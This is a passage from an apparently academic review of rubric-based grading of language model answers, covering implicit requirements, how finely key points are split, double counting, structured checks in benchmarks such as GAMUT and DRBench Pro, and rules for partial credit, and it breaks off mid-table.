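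In practice, the implicit requirements in a rubric depend on who writes it. Generalists wrote ResearchRubrics and physicians wrote the rubrics in HealthBench, so a medical point that only a doctor would notice is more likely to appear in HealthBench. It seems reasonable to include an expert's point when it could change what the user should do. By that test, a rubric would include the possible need for new radiators, which could add a lot to the bill, but not the chemical name of the refrigerant.

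### The argument for implicit points

The argument for grading on implicit requirements has three premises: users have needs they do not state, informed people largely agree on what those needs are, and an answer that ignores them is worse.

A request can have requirements that the user doesn't state. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter describe a user who asks an agent to forward a project's email thread to a new vendor, and who would not want the vendor to read internal comments about pricing. Another user, who has impaired vision, asks for help setting up video calls and needs larger fonts. In 205 such scenarios, the best of 16 models met every requirement only 48.3% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how common unstated needs are, because a model revised the scenarios until another model failed them, and the researchers discarded any that all the frontier models in their check could pass.

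There is much less evidence for the second premise. Published rubrics often contain only points that people agreed on. The annotators for *RubricBench* kept only shared points, and Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had two independent experts confirm that each scenario relied on shared expectations rather than the author's own. These are good precautions, but they remove disagreement without measuring it.

*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) gives some idea of the size of the disagreement. Five language models looked for faults in HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The models agreed closely on whether an answer met a criterion, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 to 0.88. They agreed far less on which criteria were faulty, with an average kappa between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the fault. Models are not physicians, but people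 may well show the same pattern, since checking whether an answer mentions insulation is easier than deciding whether it has to.

The third premise is true if everything else is equal. Of two boiler answers with the same length and accuracy, the one that mentions insulation is better. The better performance of expert rubrics in *RubricBench* is consistent with this, but those rubrics mixed explicit and implicit points, so the result does not isolate the value of the implicit ones. In real answers everything else is rarely equal, because each extra point makes the answer longer.

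### Valid short answers

The first objection is that implicit points are hidden requirements that lower the scores of good short answers. Suppose Answer C compares the running costs of the two systems with clear figures, recommends the heat pump and adds nothing else. It does everything the user asked, but it scores 6 out of 11, or 0.55, because it gets full credit for P1 and P2 and zero for the rest. Answer B scores 0.73, although it never gives a figure for the running costs.

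Longer reports scored higher in ResearchRubrics. Google's Gemini system wrote about 7,500 words on average and earned 67.7% of the available points, while Perplexity's system wrote about 1,800 words and earned 56.6%. The two systems also differ in other ways, and the correlation between length and score was weak among reports by the same system (0.10 to 0.28). Sharma and colleagues think longer reports score higher mainly because they cover more criteria, but they accept that their data cannot rule out the possibility that the judge simply favours length.

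Dixit and Hosseini report that GPT-5.4 labelled 65.4% of the physicians' criteria "misaligned or rigid", and that a majority of the five models did so for 55.9%. This label includes needlessly narrow requirements that the prompt did not ask for, but it also includes criteria that grade the wrong thing or contain a false assumption. The percentages therefore do not measure hidden requirements alone, and they support the objection less strongly than they seem to.

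Models may also use the label too freely. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) planted known faults in 60 expert-written rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault in each. It found every case of misalignment, but only a third of its "misaligned" verdicts were correct, and it recognised 18% of the sound rubrics as sound. Opus 4.8 is a different model and was reading whole rubrics, so its error rate doesn't apply directly to GPT-5.4, but it is a good reason to distrust the 65.4%.

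The medical rubrics also seem to omit a lot. They lacked at least one criterion implied by the prompt in 97.7% of conversations according to GPT-5.4, and in 89.1% according to a majority vote of five models. Some gaps are expected, since the benchmark has only about two criteria per conversation. Deleting every unrequested point would remove some unfair requirements but widen these gaps.

The usual reply to the objection is to keep the implicit points and mark most of them optional. But if all the points still go into one average, Answer C loses 5 of its 11 points on P3, P4 and P5, though none of them is critical. The optional label protects a short answer only if graders report mandatory and optional points separately, or require only the mandatory ones for a pass. Separate scores would describe Answer C accurately, as having 100% of the mandatory points and none of the optional ones. Sharma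 and colleagues similarly note that a score of 60% could mean dangerous gaps or just a lack of polish. If a user asks for a one-sentence answer, the optional points should probably come off the list.

### Personal and cultural expectations

The second objection is that rubric writers may mistake their own habits for what any informed person would expect. A writer from a hot country, where people use heat pumps to cool their homes, might require an answer to mention cooling, though a user in Norway could reasonably see no need for it.

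Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) studied grading in a field where much of the relevant knowledge is local in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*. Expert native speakers wrote 103 questions with rubrics, 70 for Egyptian Arabic and 33 for Iraqi Arabic, split about evenly between cultural and linguistic questions. They then graded 302 answers from three models. Five model judges graded the same answers with the same rubrics, except that no judge graded an answer from its own company's model.

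One Iraqi question asks for the everyday names of the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar banknotes, which come from the notes' colours, red and green. The rubric gives points for each name and for the explanation, and deducts points for errors the expert found in the answer being graded, such as giving the slang for 250 dinars as the name of the 25,000 note. One model's answer earned none of the positive points and made six errors, so it scored −26 out of a possible 37.

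All five judges' scores differed more from the experts' on cultural questions, by an average of 12.0 to 15.4 percentage points depending on the judge, than on linguistic ones, where the range was 8.2 to 11.5. The difference between a judge's two averages was smallest for Qwen Plus, at 1.8 points, and largest for Grok 4.3, at 4.8. Abdoli and colleagues conclude that the main weakness of model judges is implicit cultural reasoning, in which the judge has to decide what a native speaker would find authentic.

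The data support this conclusion only indirectly. The study compared whole questions and left the comparison of explicit and implicit criteria to future work. Cultural questions also don't consist mainly of implicit criteria. In the banknote rubric, the experts labelled 10 of the 11 criteria explicit, and the only implicit one was the use of authentic Iraqi dialect. The study also uses "implicit" differently, to mean criteria that need a native speaker's knowledge, whether or not the user asked for the point.

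ResearchRubrics allows a comparison by category, and its judges did no worse on implicit criteria. These made up 35% to 42% of the disagreements between judges and people, about the same as their share of all criteria. Disagreement was slightly more common on references and synthesis, and more common on optional points than on mandatory ones. Judges may therefore grade unrequested points well in general but do poorly when a point requires local knowledge. Abdoli and colleagues tell their rubric writers to put such knowledge in the criterion itself, so that the judge does not have to supply it.

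The Arabic study has clearer evidence that the people who write and apply rubrics differ. For the same number of answers, the Iraqi experts recorded about 117 times as many cultural misattributions as the Egyptian experts and about 39 times as many cases of ambiguous framing. For invented facts, which leave less room for opinion, the ratio was only 1.7. Models may know less about Iraqi culture, but Abdoli and colleagues think much of the difference comes from the Iraqi experts grading more strictly. Only one expert graded each answer, so they could not separate the two causes.

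One reply to this objection is to demand evidence that a point is essential before it goes on the list. Educational researchers have used a simple measure for this since 1975, the content validity ratio. If *n* of *N* experts call a point essential, the ratio is

(*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

The ratio is 1 if all the experts call a point essential, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if none do. If four of five heating engineers called the insulation point essential, its ratio would be (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6. If only two called the point about the outdoor unit's noise essential, its ratio would be −0.2, and the point should be optional or removed from the list.

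Aich and colleagues applied this measure to expert-written rubrics for professional and computing tasks. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the criteria that the panel considered less essential tended to have larger weights. But the panel was GPT-5.5 playing five specialists, so this shows only that the rubric writers disagreed with a model's simulation of expert opinion. The five simulated experts may also share blind spots. A panel of real people would provide better evidence, though it would have to include people from the user's background to answer the cultural objection. Such a panel is expensive, but it could be reserved for implicit points with high weights, where a mistake does the most damage.

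### Failures on implicit points

Sharma and colleagues tested three deep research systems from 2025, made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Their main results attribute 45% to 50% of all failures to implicit reasoning and synthesis together, but their discussion gives the same range for implicit criteria alone. The chart in the conference version fits the discussion, since it shows 45% to 49% for implicit criteria and a separate 25% to 29% for synthesis.

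Both wordings describe a share of failures, not a failure rate. For each task with implicit criteria, Sharma and colleagues divided the number of failed implicit criteria by the total number of failed criteria, then averaged the results over those tasks. A category can have a large share just because it contains many criteria. Suppose a rubric has ten implicit and five explicit criteria, and an answer misses four of the implicit and two of the explicit ones. Both kinds have a failure rate of 40%, but two thirds of the failures are implicit.

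Implicit criteria make up 39.4% of ResearchRubrics, so they would account for roughly that share of failures if all criteria were equally hard. They account for 45% to 49% of failures, which suggests that the systems failed them about a quarter to a half more often than the other criteria. This estimate is rough because the averages give every task equal weight, regardless of how many criteria the systems failed on it. Implicit criteria still seem to have been harder for the systems, though by less than "half of all failures" implies.

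Sharma and colleagues also report that most implicit failures were on optional criteria, while most explicit failures were on mandatory ones. They infer that the systems meet basic implicit requirements but miss the finer points that distinguish professional work. Their chart of this comparison shows 46% to 54% for mandatory implicit criteria and 60% to 62% for optional ones, depending on whether partial credit was allowed. Each pair adds up to more than 100%, so the figures are not shares of a single total, and readers cannot tell from them how many mandatory implicit criteria the systems met. A system that missed a third of those criteria would be a poor source of advice for the user with the carbon monoxide alarm, even if it missed optional ones more often.

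## How much one key point should contain

Granularity is how much content one key point holds. A point is atomic if it holds exactly one thing a judge can check. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics*, Chen and colleagues tell the model that drafts their rubrics to put "exactly one indivisible concept" in each check. They also ban verbs such as "explain" and "discuss" as too subjective, and require each check to make sense on its own.

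How much a key point contains is separate from how much text the judge reads. For example, a judge can read a 5,000-word report to check for one date. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes between dividing a criterion into smaller items and applying criteria to smaller stretches of text, such as single reasoning steps.

A simple test of atomicity is whether an answer could meet one part of the point and miss another. By this test, P1 in the boiler rubric ("compares running costs") is not atomic, because an answer could give the yearly cost of gas and leave out electricity. But dividing it into "gives the cost of running a boiler" and "gives the cost of running a heat pump" loses the comparison. An answer could meet both new points with a monthly figure for a flat and a yearly figure for a large house. A rubric writer therefore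 has to stop dividing when an answer could meet every piece without giving the user what they need.

### Compound points

Suppose the rubric writer merges P3 and P4 into one key point with weight 4: "gives the upfront cost and says the result depends on insulation". One answer gives the price but ignores insulation, and another mentions insulation but gives no price. If the judge can give partial credit, both answers score 2 out of 4, as they would have with separate key points. But both verdicts are now "partial", so a developer reading hundreds of them can't tell whether the model needs to get better at prices or at asking about the house.

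If the judge can only pass or fail a point, the problem also affects the score. Both answers earn nothing, the same as an answer that mentions neither subject.

A key point whose parts are joined by "or" does not have this problem, because it is a single requirement that can be met in more than one way. An answer fully meets P5 if it covers either the space or the noise of the outdoor unit.

### Double counting

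Splitting has the opposite risk. Suppose a model rewrites P5 as four points: the outdoor unit needs space, it needs clearance around it, the user should check for a suitable spot, and the site limits what the user can install. Each new point keeps the old weight of 1, so the outdoor unit counts four times as much as before relative to every other point. Answer A's one sentence about clear space plausibly earns full credit on all four, while Answer B, which only mentions an outdoor unit, gets partial credit four times.

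| | P5 as one point | P5 as four points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of total weight | 1/11 (9%) | 4/14 (29%) |
| Answer A | 7/11 = 0.64 | 10/14 = 0.71 |
| Answer B | 8/11 = 0.73 | 9.5/14 = 0.68 |

The ranking has reversed because of the least important point in the rubric, although neither answer has changed. Giving each new point a weight of 0.25 would restore the old scores, but this rubric's weights range from 1 to 3.

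A rubric can also penalize one error several times even when its points don't repeat each other. For example, it might have separate points for the price of the heat pump, the total with installation, the extra cost compared with a new boiler, and the years needed to recover that extra cost. An answer that starts with the wrong price and then calculates correctly will get all four wrong. The rubric writer could keep only the last figure, since the user will act on it, or give the intermediate figures little weight.

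Dhole and Agichtein found that many of RubricRAG's generated rubrics, including the one for the woman in labour, also contained overlapping criteria. They suggest merging criteria that express the same concept.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, give a mathematical account of why overlapping points add so little. They treat each criterion as a noisy vote on which of two answers is better. In the simplest case, *m* criteria have equal weights, each leans towards the better answer by the same average amount *μ*, their errors have the same variance *σ*², and every pair of errors has the same correlation *ρ*. The probability that the total score picks the worse answer is then at most

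exp( −(*μ*² / 2*σ*²) × *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) )

The last fraction gives the effective number of independent criteria. Four criteria with uncorrelated errors count as four. With a correlation of 0.5 they count as 4/2.5 = 1.6, and four copies of the same criterion count as one. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand criteria count as fewer than two. Splitting a point therefore improves the judgment only insofar as an answer can pass some of the pieces and fail others. The formula also assumes that the better answer scores higher on average on every criterion, which may not hold for a badly written criterion.

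Their remedy is to measure how the criteria's scores vary together and reduce the weights of those that overlap. If Σ is the criteria's covariance matrix, the weights are proportional to Σ^(−1/2) multiplied by a vector of ones. Four perfectly correlated copies of a criterion would each get half the weight of an independent criterion with the same variance. Together they would count twice as much as the independent criterion instead of four times as much, so the remedy reduces double counting but doesn't eliminate it.

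### Open sets, order and patterns

Some requirements don't fit a flat list of independent facts, however finely the facts are divided. Suppose the user also asks for some quiet heat pump models, and ten models on the market qualify. A good answer might name any three. If the rubric has a point for each of the ten, that answer earns only 30% of the credit, even though it does exactly what the user wanted. If the rubric lists only three of the ten, an equally good answer that names three others earns nothing.

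Separate key points can also miss mistakes in the order of steps. A sensible plan is to insulate the house, measure how much heat it loses, and then choose the size of the heat pump. An answer that recommends choosing the size first would still pass if each step were a separate point, but the user could end up with a heat pump that is too large for the insulated house.

A flat list of items also doesn't state any pattern across them. Chen and colleagues give the example of a dish that cooks make with different red meats. An answer could name several of the meats without saying that the dish nearly always contains red meat, and a reader might not notice the pattern.

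Chen and colleagues argue that if a rubric writer described all this in a paragraph and let the judge weigh it, the judge would go back to forming an overall impression, the unreliable kind of grading that rubrics are supposed to replace.

### GAMUT's compiled checks

Their solution is to write the rubric in one format and grade with another. A writer first produces a "meta-rubric", which describes how the content of a good answer fits together. Fixed rules then turn it into a flat list of simple checks, and the judge sees only that list.

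Chen and colleagues at Meta applied this to GAMUT, a 2026 benchmark of 1,813 questions that someone wearing smart glasses might ask about an object in view. Each item in a meta-rubric belongs to one of three tiers. A correct answer must contain the Answer-Critical items, Valuable items improve the answer substantially, and Context items add helpful background. Each item also has one of five types, which determines the checks it produces.

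| Type | Content | Resulting checks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Knowledge | one fact, such as a date | one check |
| Strict List | a set whose members must all appear, such as a dish's core ingredients | one check per member |
| Flexible List | a pool of valid options, of which a good answer names enough | one or two minimum thresholds, plus extra credit one tier lower |
| Process | steps in a meaningful order | one check per step, plus checks on the order |
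| Relationship | a connection or contrast between things | one check for naming the related thing, plus one per aspect of the connection |

A list or process can also have a "meta-insight", such as the pattern about red meat. The writer makes this insight a single check, in whichever tier they choose.

The rules for flexible lists do most of the work. Take an Answer-Critical list of seven dishes that use a certain ingredient. It produces one Answer-Critical check, "mention at least 2 of the following", which spells out all seven names so that the judge needs no other information. It also produces seven Valuable checks, one for each dish. Leaving partial credit aside, different answers would do as follows:

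| Dishes in the answer | Answer-Critical check | Valuable checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| one from the list | fail | 1 of 7 |
| the first two on the list | pass | 2 of 7 |
| the last two on the list | pass | 2 of 7 |
| two from the list and one other dish | pass | 2 of 7 |
| all seven | pass | 7 of 7 |

Two answers that name different dishes get the same result. An answer with two dishes fully meets the critical requirement, whereas it would have scored 29% with seven separate mandatory points. Naming more dishes still raises the score, but only through the Valuable tier, which has less weight.

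A list of more than seven options gets a few higher thresholds instead of a check for each option, because dozens of minor checks would outweigh the rest. For a Critical list of 12 options, the writer might set a Critical threshold of two and Valuable thresholds of five and 12. Context lists of any length get only thresholds, because there is no lower tier for the individual options.

When an item describes a process, each required step gets a check in the item's own tier, and each optional step gets one in the tier below. Another check covers the order of the required steps. If there are optional steps, a further check, also one tier lower, covers the order of the whole sequence. The rubric for jollof rice, a West African dish, has both order checks for its cooking method. An order check ignores missing steps and fails only if the steps that appear are in the wrong order. As worded, it would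 pass an answer that names only one step, so it is useful only alongside the checks for each step.

The method still allows some double counting, because an answer that names two of the seven dishes passes three checks with two facts. The rules limit the effect by moving the individual dishes down a tier. The writer must still judge how many dishes are enough, as with the requirement for five "key domains of society" in the ResearchRubrics prompt about social media. The writer also chooses which dishes to list, and a valid dish that the writer didn't think of neither earns nor loses points.

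The average GAMUT question has 15.2 checks, of which 5.9 are Answer-Critical, 5.8 Valuable and 3.5 Context. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the rubrics from web searches. A general pool of annotators could not improve on the drafts, so a small in-house team revised them. The team edited the final checks directly and used the meta-rubric to spot missing list items or steps out of order.

Chen and colleagues report that 98% of the questions needed at least one item beyond isolated facts, and more than half needed two or more kinds of structure. Flexible lists were the most common kind.

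| Structure | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Flexible List | 86% |
| Strict List | 49% |
| Process | 17% |
| Meta-insight | 13% |
| Relationship | 6% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a flat rubric would be wrong for 98% of the questions. That is somewhat too strong, because a strict list compiles into one check per member, just as in a flat rubric. The 86% with flexible lists is a safer figure, since a flat list of required facts has no equivalent of their threshold checks. Neither figure is an estimate for questions in general, because they selected questions that need several paragraphs to answer and instructed the model to record sets of options and sequences of steps as lists and processes. The percentages also don't show that the compiled checks grade answers better than a flat list would, which would require comparing both with human ratings.

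### DRBench Pro's knowledge tree

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison for a different kind of structure. The benchmark measures how much of a subject deep research systems cover in their reports. It keeps every key point small and records how the points connect.

Huang and colleagues drew the key points from Wikipedia, starting with 48 articles, such as those on the Cray-1 supercomputer and the temperance movement. From each one, a program followed links up to three steps away, while Claude Opus 4.8 chose which links to keep. This produced a tree with articles as nodes and links as edges. Each edge becomes one key point, which a report satisfies by covering the relationship between the two subjects.

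Each research task uses ten branches of a tree, where a branch is one article directly below the root and everything under it. The same model writes a natural research question covering those branches without listing the hidden subjects. The 144 tasks have 44,102 key points, or about 306 per task.

With so many points, a flat count mostly measures how many small details a report covers. Of the points, 80% are three steps from the root of the tree and only 3% are one step away, so a report could cover every main direction of the subject and gain almost nothing for it. Huang and colleagues therefore calculate separate scores for breadth and depth, working from the leaves back to the root.

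Let *x* be 1 if the report covers the edge leading to a node and 0 if it doesn't. At the end of a chain, breadth and depth both equal *x*. At any other node below the root:

- breadth = 0.6*x* + 0.4 × (average breadth of the nodes below)
- depth = 0.25*x* + 0.75*d* × (1 if *x* = 1, or 0.75 if *x* = 0)

Here *d* is a weighted average of the depth scores of the nodes below. The highest score has weight 1, the next 0.5, the next 0.25 and so on, so a report can score well by following one chain a long way. The factor of 0.75 reduces the credit for details when the report omits the link that leads to them. The task's breadth score is the plain average over its branches, and its depth score uses the same weighted average as *d*. The overall score is the square root of breadth times depth, so a report needs both to score well.

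A small tree shows the effect. Suppose the subject is replacing a boiler and there are two branches, running costs and installation. Below running costs are electricity tariffs and cold-weather performance, and below installation are radiators and the outdoor unit. That makes six edges. Three reports each cover three of them:

| Report covers | Flat count | Breadth | Depth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
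| running costs and both details below it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| both main subjects and one detail | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| three details, neither main subject | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

The flat count gives the three reports the same score. The tree scores rank the report with disconnected details last and show that the other two have different strengths.

The formula also changes how much each level matters in a full-sized task. If every node has its maximum of five nodes below it, the ten edges next to the root account for 60% of the breadth score, the edges at the second step for 24%, and those at the third for 16%.

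Huang and colleagues tested the scores on 72 reports, written by six systems for 12 tasks. Three experts rated every report from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality. For each task, the researchers calculated Spearman's coefficient between the average expert rating and each automatic score, then averaged the coefficients over the 12 tasks. The automatic scores all used the same verdicts on individual points and differed only in how they combined them.

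| Expert rating | Scoring method | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | tree scores | 0.833 |
| Overall quality | each level of the tree counts equally | 0.718 |
| Overall quality | flat count | 0.597 |
| Breadth | tree score | 0.777 |
| Breadth | share of branches with any point covered | 0.592 |
| Depth | tree score | 0.813 |
| Depth | tree score without the reduction for skipped links | 0.761 |

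Part of the improvement comes from keeping the third level from dominating. Counting the levels equally raises the correlation from 0.597 to 0.718. The rest comes from using the connections between points. The measure based on whole branches did poorly because it is too coarse. It gave both reports the same score in 26% of pairs, compared with under 1% for the tree score.

These results are good evidence that the structure of a very long list matters, but each correlation compares only six reports. The experts also rated breadth and depth alongside overall quality. This may have led them to judge overall quality by those two measures, which would favour a formula that combines them. A flat count is also an especially weak baseline when four fifths of the points are remote details. Structure would help much less on a rubric with five points, like the one for the boiler.

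Separate scores for depth and breadth can show differences that a total doesn't. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research scored higher on depth than the same company's Sonar Reasoning Pro (54.1% against 50.2%) but slightly lower on breadth (40.0% against 40.9%). The best system, Claude Opus 5, scored 57.0% overall. The points come from Wikipedia's links, and no reader would expect a report to cover all 306, so this score doesn't mean that its reports lacked 43% of what readers needed.

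### General and specific criteria

Very broad criteria, such as "accuracy", are at the other end of the scale from single links. Dhole and Agichtein compared four levels of detail on conversations from HealthBench, using criteria that its physicians and developers had already written:

1. no rubric, with the judge giving a single score
2. five general qualities: accuracy, communication, completeness, awareness of context and following instructions
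3. 37 more specific criteria, each shared by many conversations
4. the physicians' criteria for the particular conversation

Qwen models of several sizes acted as judges and had to score a good reply, written by a physician, above a bad one. They were consistently most accurate with the query-specific criteria, and the 37 shared criteria also worked better than no rubric. The judges often found that both replies met the broader, shared criteria, so the scores tied.

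The way Dhole and Agichtein made the bad replies probably exaggerates the advantage of specific criteria. They had a model answer each query while following rubrics written for other, randomly chosen queries. Such a reply may well be clear and medically accurate but about the wrong things, a fault that a judge is more likely to catch with query-specific criteria than with general ones. Ordinary bad answers are usually on the right subject. The levels also differ in more than size, since a judge must supply more medical knowledge to apply "completeness" than to apply "mentions cord prolapse".

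### Splitting broad criteria

One practical rule is to split a point when too many answers tie by satisfying it. Shen and colleagues built this rule into a method called Recursive Rubric Decomposition. A model takes the query and eight sample answers, four each from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and writes a first set of criteria. If more than two of the answers satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. They compare this to a doctor who finds signs of inflammation, which fit several diseases, and orders more specific tests.

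Two filters then remove bad criteria. One discards any criterion that favours answers from a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, over GPT-4o's. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this filter can go wrong where people prefer caution or brevity, and advise switching it off then. The other filter removes criteria that largely repeat existing ones. Splitting and filtering continue until the filters have rejected 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

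The table shows how often GPT-4o picked the better answer on 350 pairs from JudgeBench and on a larger set of human preferences called PPE.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| none | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| written from the query alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| written with sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| plus splitting and filtering, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| plus weights that allow for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% |

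Most of the 17.7-percentage-point gain on JudgeBench came from showing the model sample answers. Splitting and filtering together added 3.2 points on JudgeBench and 6.5 on PPE, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The first set of criteria also matters a lot. When Shen and colleagues replaced Gemini's sample answers with some from a small Llama model, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 73.3% to 60.3%. They suggest that splitting works best with strong samples, since a criterion that several strong answers satisfy is clearly too broad.

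Shen and colleagues warn that too much splitting can produce criteria that track quirks of the sample answers, such as their style, instead of anything people care about. When they let the process run until the filters had rejected 20 proposals instead of 15, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights, but only from 73.3% to 73.1% with weights that allow for overlap. Double counting would produce this pattern, although the 3.7-point drop is only about 13 of 350 pairs and could partly be chance.

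Splitting key points that most answers satisfy works well for comparing good answers. It is less suitable for checking whether an answer is adequate, because a point like P2 can be essential even if every sample answer satisfies it. A rubric that checks adequacy should keep such points whole.

### The judge's ability

The best granularity may also depend on the judge. According to Shan and Shao, recent work on rubrics that change during training suggests that smaller judges need more precise criteria, while larger ones can use coarser ones. This is plausible, since a capable judge can infer what a broad criterion involves, but the evidence is limited. Shen and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 405B as both rubric writer and judge. Splitting and filtering helped it more than they helped GPT-4o on JudgeBench (5.1 points against 3.2), but less on PPE (2.3 against 6.5). Both models are large,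 and each used its own rubrics, so the comparison provides little evidence about weak judges.

A key point's precision is also easy to confuse with its size. Shan and Shao give an example from EvoLM, a system that rewrites its criteria as the model in training improves. One criterion began as "Ensure mathematical accuracy" and became a statement that the answer is 144, derived from a perimeter of 48. The new criterion covers less, but it contains the solution, so a judge that is poor at mathematics can apply it. For the boiler query, a strong judge can probably work with "compares running costs". A weaker one may do better with "gives a yearly running cost for both systems in the same house". This is still one point, but it leaves less for the judge to work out.

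## Full, partial and zero credit

A judge gives partial credit when an answer contains some but not all of what a key point requires. Most methods then count the point as half met. But "partial" covers several different faults, and researchers disagree about which deserve half a point.

A developer who sees only a verdict of "partial" can't tell whether the model left something out, was vague or made a mistake. P1 in the boiler rubric, for example, requires a comparison of running costs, and a judge could reasonably give partial credit to all four of the following answers. One might give the yearly cost of gas but leave out electricity, which meets half of a compound point. Answer B says that a heat pump is "usually cheaper to run", which is right but imprecise. A third might say that heat pump owners seem happy with their bills, which only hints at a comparison. A fourth might give figures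 for both systems but get one of them slightly wrong.

Yu and colleagues' method, WIMPE (Weighted Importance Multi-Point Evaluation), splits a reference answer into key points and checks other answers against them. One of their questions asks what guests think of a hotel's location. One key point describes the hotel as a peaceful oasis one block from Duval Street. A model's answer said two blocks, and the judge gave it 0.5 because the distance was wrong. Another key point says that the Old Town attractions are within walking or biking distance. The answer said only that it was easy to walk to local amenities, and the judge gave it 0.5 for being vague.

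Yu and colleagues also sorted the judge's explanations by type of error. Verdicts of 0.5 mostly went with vague answers and wrong information, and verdicts of 0 with missing or irrelevant content. The sorting is rough because it relied on phrases such as "not explicit" and "rather than", but it suggests that a verdict of 0.5 regularly covers both imprecision and error.

### The written rules

A judge's instructions can settle some of these cases in advance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the strictest instructions of those compared here, in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*. They tested 30 language models on 941 decisions in the care of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat. Specialists wrote templates for the criteria, a model filled in each patient's details, and the specialists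 reviewed the result. The rubrics have 17,688 criteria in all.

| Rule | When the judge gives partial credit | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pradeep and colleagues | the answer partially captures the nugget | 0 in the main score |
| Sharma and colleagues | some elements are present but incomplete, lacking depth or missing important aspects | 0.5 |
| Yu and colleagues | the answer partially covers the point, explicitly or implicitly | 0.5 |
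| Chen and colleagues | the answer is right in direction but imprecise | 0.5 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | the content is correct but incomplete, with no relevant error, and the criterion permits partial credit | 0.5 |

The AutoNuggetizer prompt of Pradeep and colleagues doesn't define "partially" any further. It also requires GPT-4o to return only a list of labels, without explanations, so nobody can check how the model interpreted the word. Partial support gets no credit in the main score, so an answer loses credit for a whole nugget if the judge mistakes full support for partial, but its score doesn't change if the judge mistakes partial support for none.

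Sharma and colleagues give longer definitions, but two of them overlap. A criterion is "not satisfied" if key elements are missing, incorrect or inadequately addressed, and "partially satisfied" if the answer is missing important aspects. An answer that omits one important element fits both. A judge can also use the phrase "lacking depth" to withhold half the credit from an answer that includes everything the criterion names.

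Their judge must ignore anything the answer only implies, whereas the judge in WIMPE may count it. A vague hint can therefore earn half a point in WIMPE but nothing from their judge.

The GAMUT benchmark limits each check to one concept, so an answer will seldom meet half of a compound point. Partial credit therefore mainly covers imprecise answers. Chen and colleagues, who created the benchmark, give the example of an answer that names the right genus of a plant or animal but not the species.

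In the cancer study, the specialists allow partial credit only for particular criteria, and only if the content has no relevant errors. Placing the hotel two blocks from Duval Street would count as an error and lose half a point under these rules. The same sentence would therefore gain 0.5 from one judge and lose 0.5 from another, even if both understood it perfectly.

### The boiler answers under two rules

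To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose all five key points in the boiler rubric count equally. Answer A fully meets P1, P2 and P5 and misses the other two, so it scores 3/5 = 0.60 whatever the rule on partial credit.

Answer B's score depends heavily on the rule. The answer calls a heat pump "usually cheaper to run" (P1) and the installation "expensive" (P3), and it mentions an outdoor unit without describing its size or noise (P5). A judge following WIMPE's instructions could give half a point for each. With full credit for P2 and P4, Answer B scores 3.5/5 = 0.70, which is higher than Answer A's score.

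Under the cancer-care rule, the rubric writer must first decide which key points permit partial credit. P1 is a good candidate because an answer can correctly say which system is cheaper without giving figures. P3 requires a cost, and the word "expensive" doesn't provide one. P5 already accepts either space or noise, and Answer B mentions neither. If the writer makes P3 and P5 all-or-nothing, Answer B scores 2.5/5 = 0.50 and ranks below Answer A.

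The table adds two simpler treatments, in which partial verdicts count as nothing or as full credit.

| Treatment of partial verdicts | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| half a point on every key point | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| half a point on P1 only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| nothing | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| a full point | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Answer B can score anywhere from 0.40 to 1.00 depending on the rule, even though it gives no figures. The choice of rule most affects answers that only hint at each key point, and language models often write such answers.

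### The argument for two verdicts

If graders can't agree on what counts as partial credit, one option is to drop it and ask only whether the answer meets the key point. The argument is that inconsistent partial verdicts add noise to the score.

The main evidence comes from two studies that compared model judges with people. Sharma and colleagues had nine experts grade 303 research reports, one from each of three systems on each of 101 prompts. Huang and colleagues, who built DRBench Pro, used 3,695 human-reviewed verdicts on 12 reports. Both studies measured agreement by Macro-F1, which counts each label equally, however rare. The ranges in the table are for the three research systems.

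| Study | Judge | Macro-F1, two verdicts | Macro-F1, three verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-5 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.54–0.55 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.53 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72–0.76 | 0.56–0.57 |
| Huang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.893 | 0.806 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.865 | 0.630 |
| | Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.840 | 0.718 |

Every judge agreed with people more closely when there were two verdicts. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power". Huang and colleagues count a partly covered link as uncovered in their breadth and depth scores, and cite the same pattern as their reason.

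People and models also give partial credit at very different rates. Pradeep and colleagues had NIST assessors and GPT-4o check the same answers against the same nuggets. The table shows how often the assessors and GPT-4o chose each verdict.

| Nuggets | Grader | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
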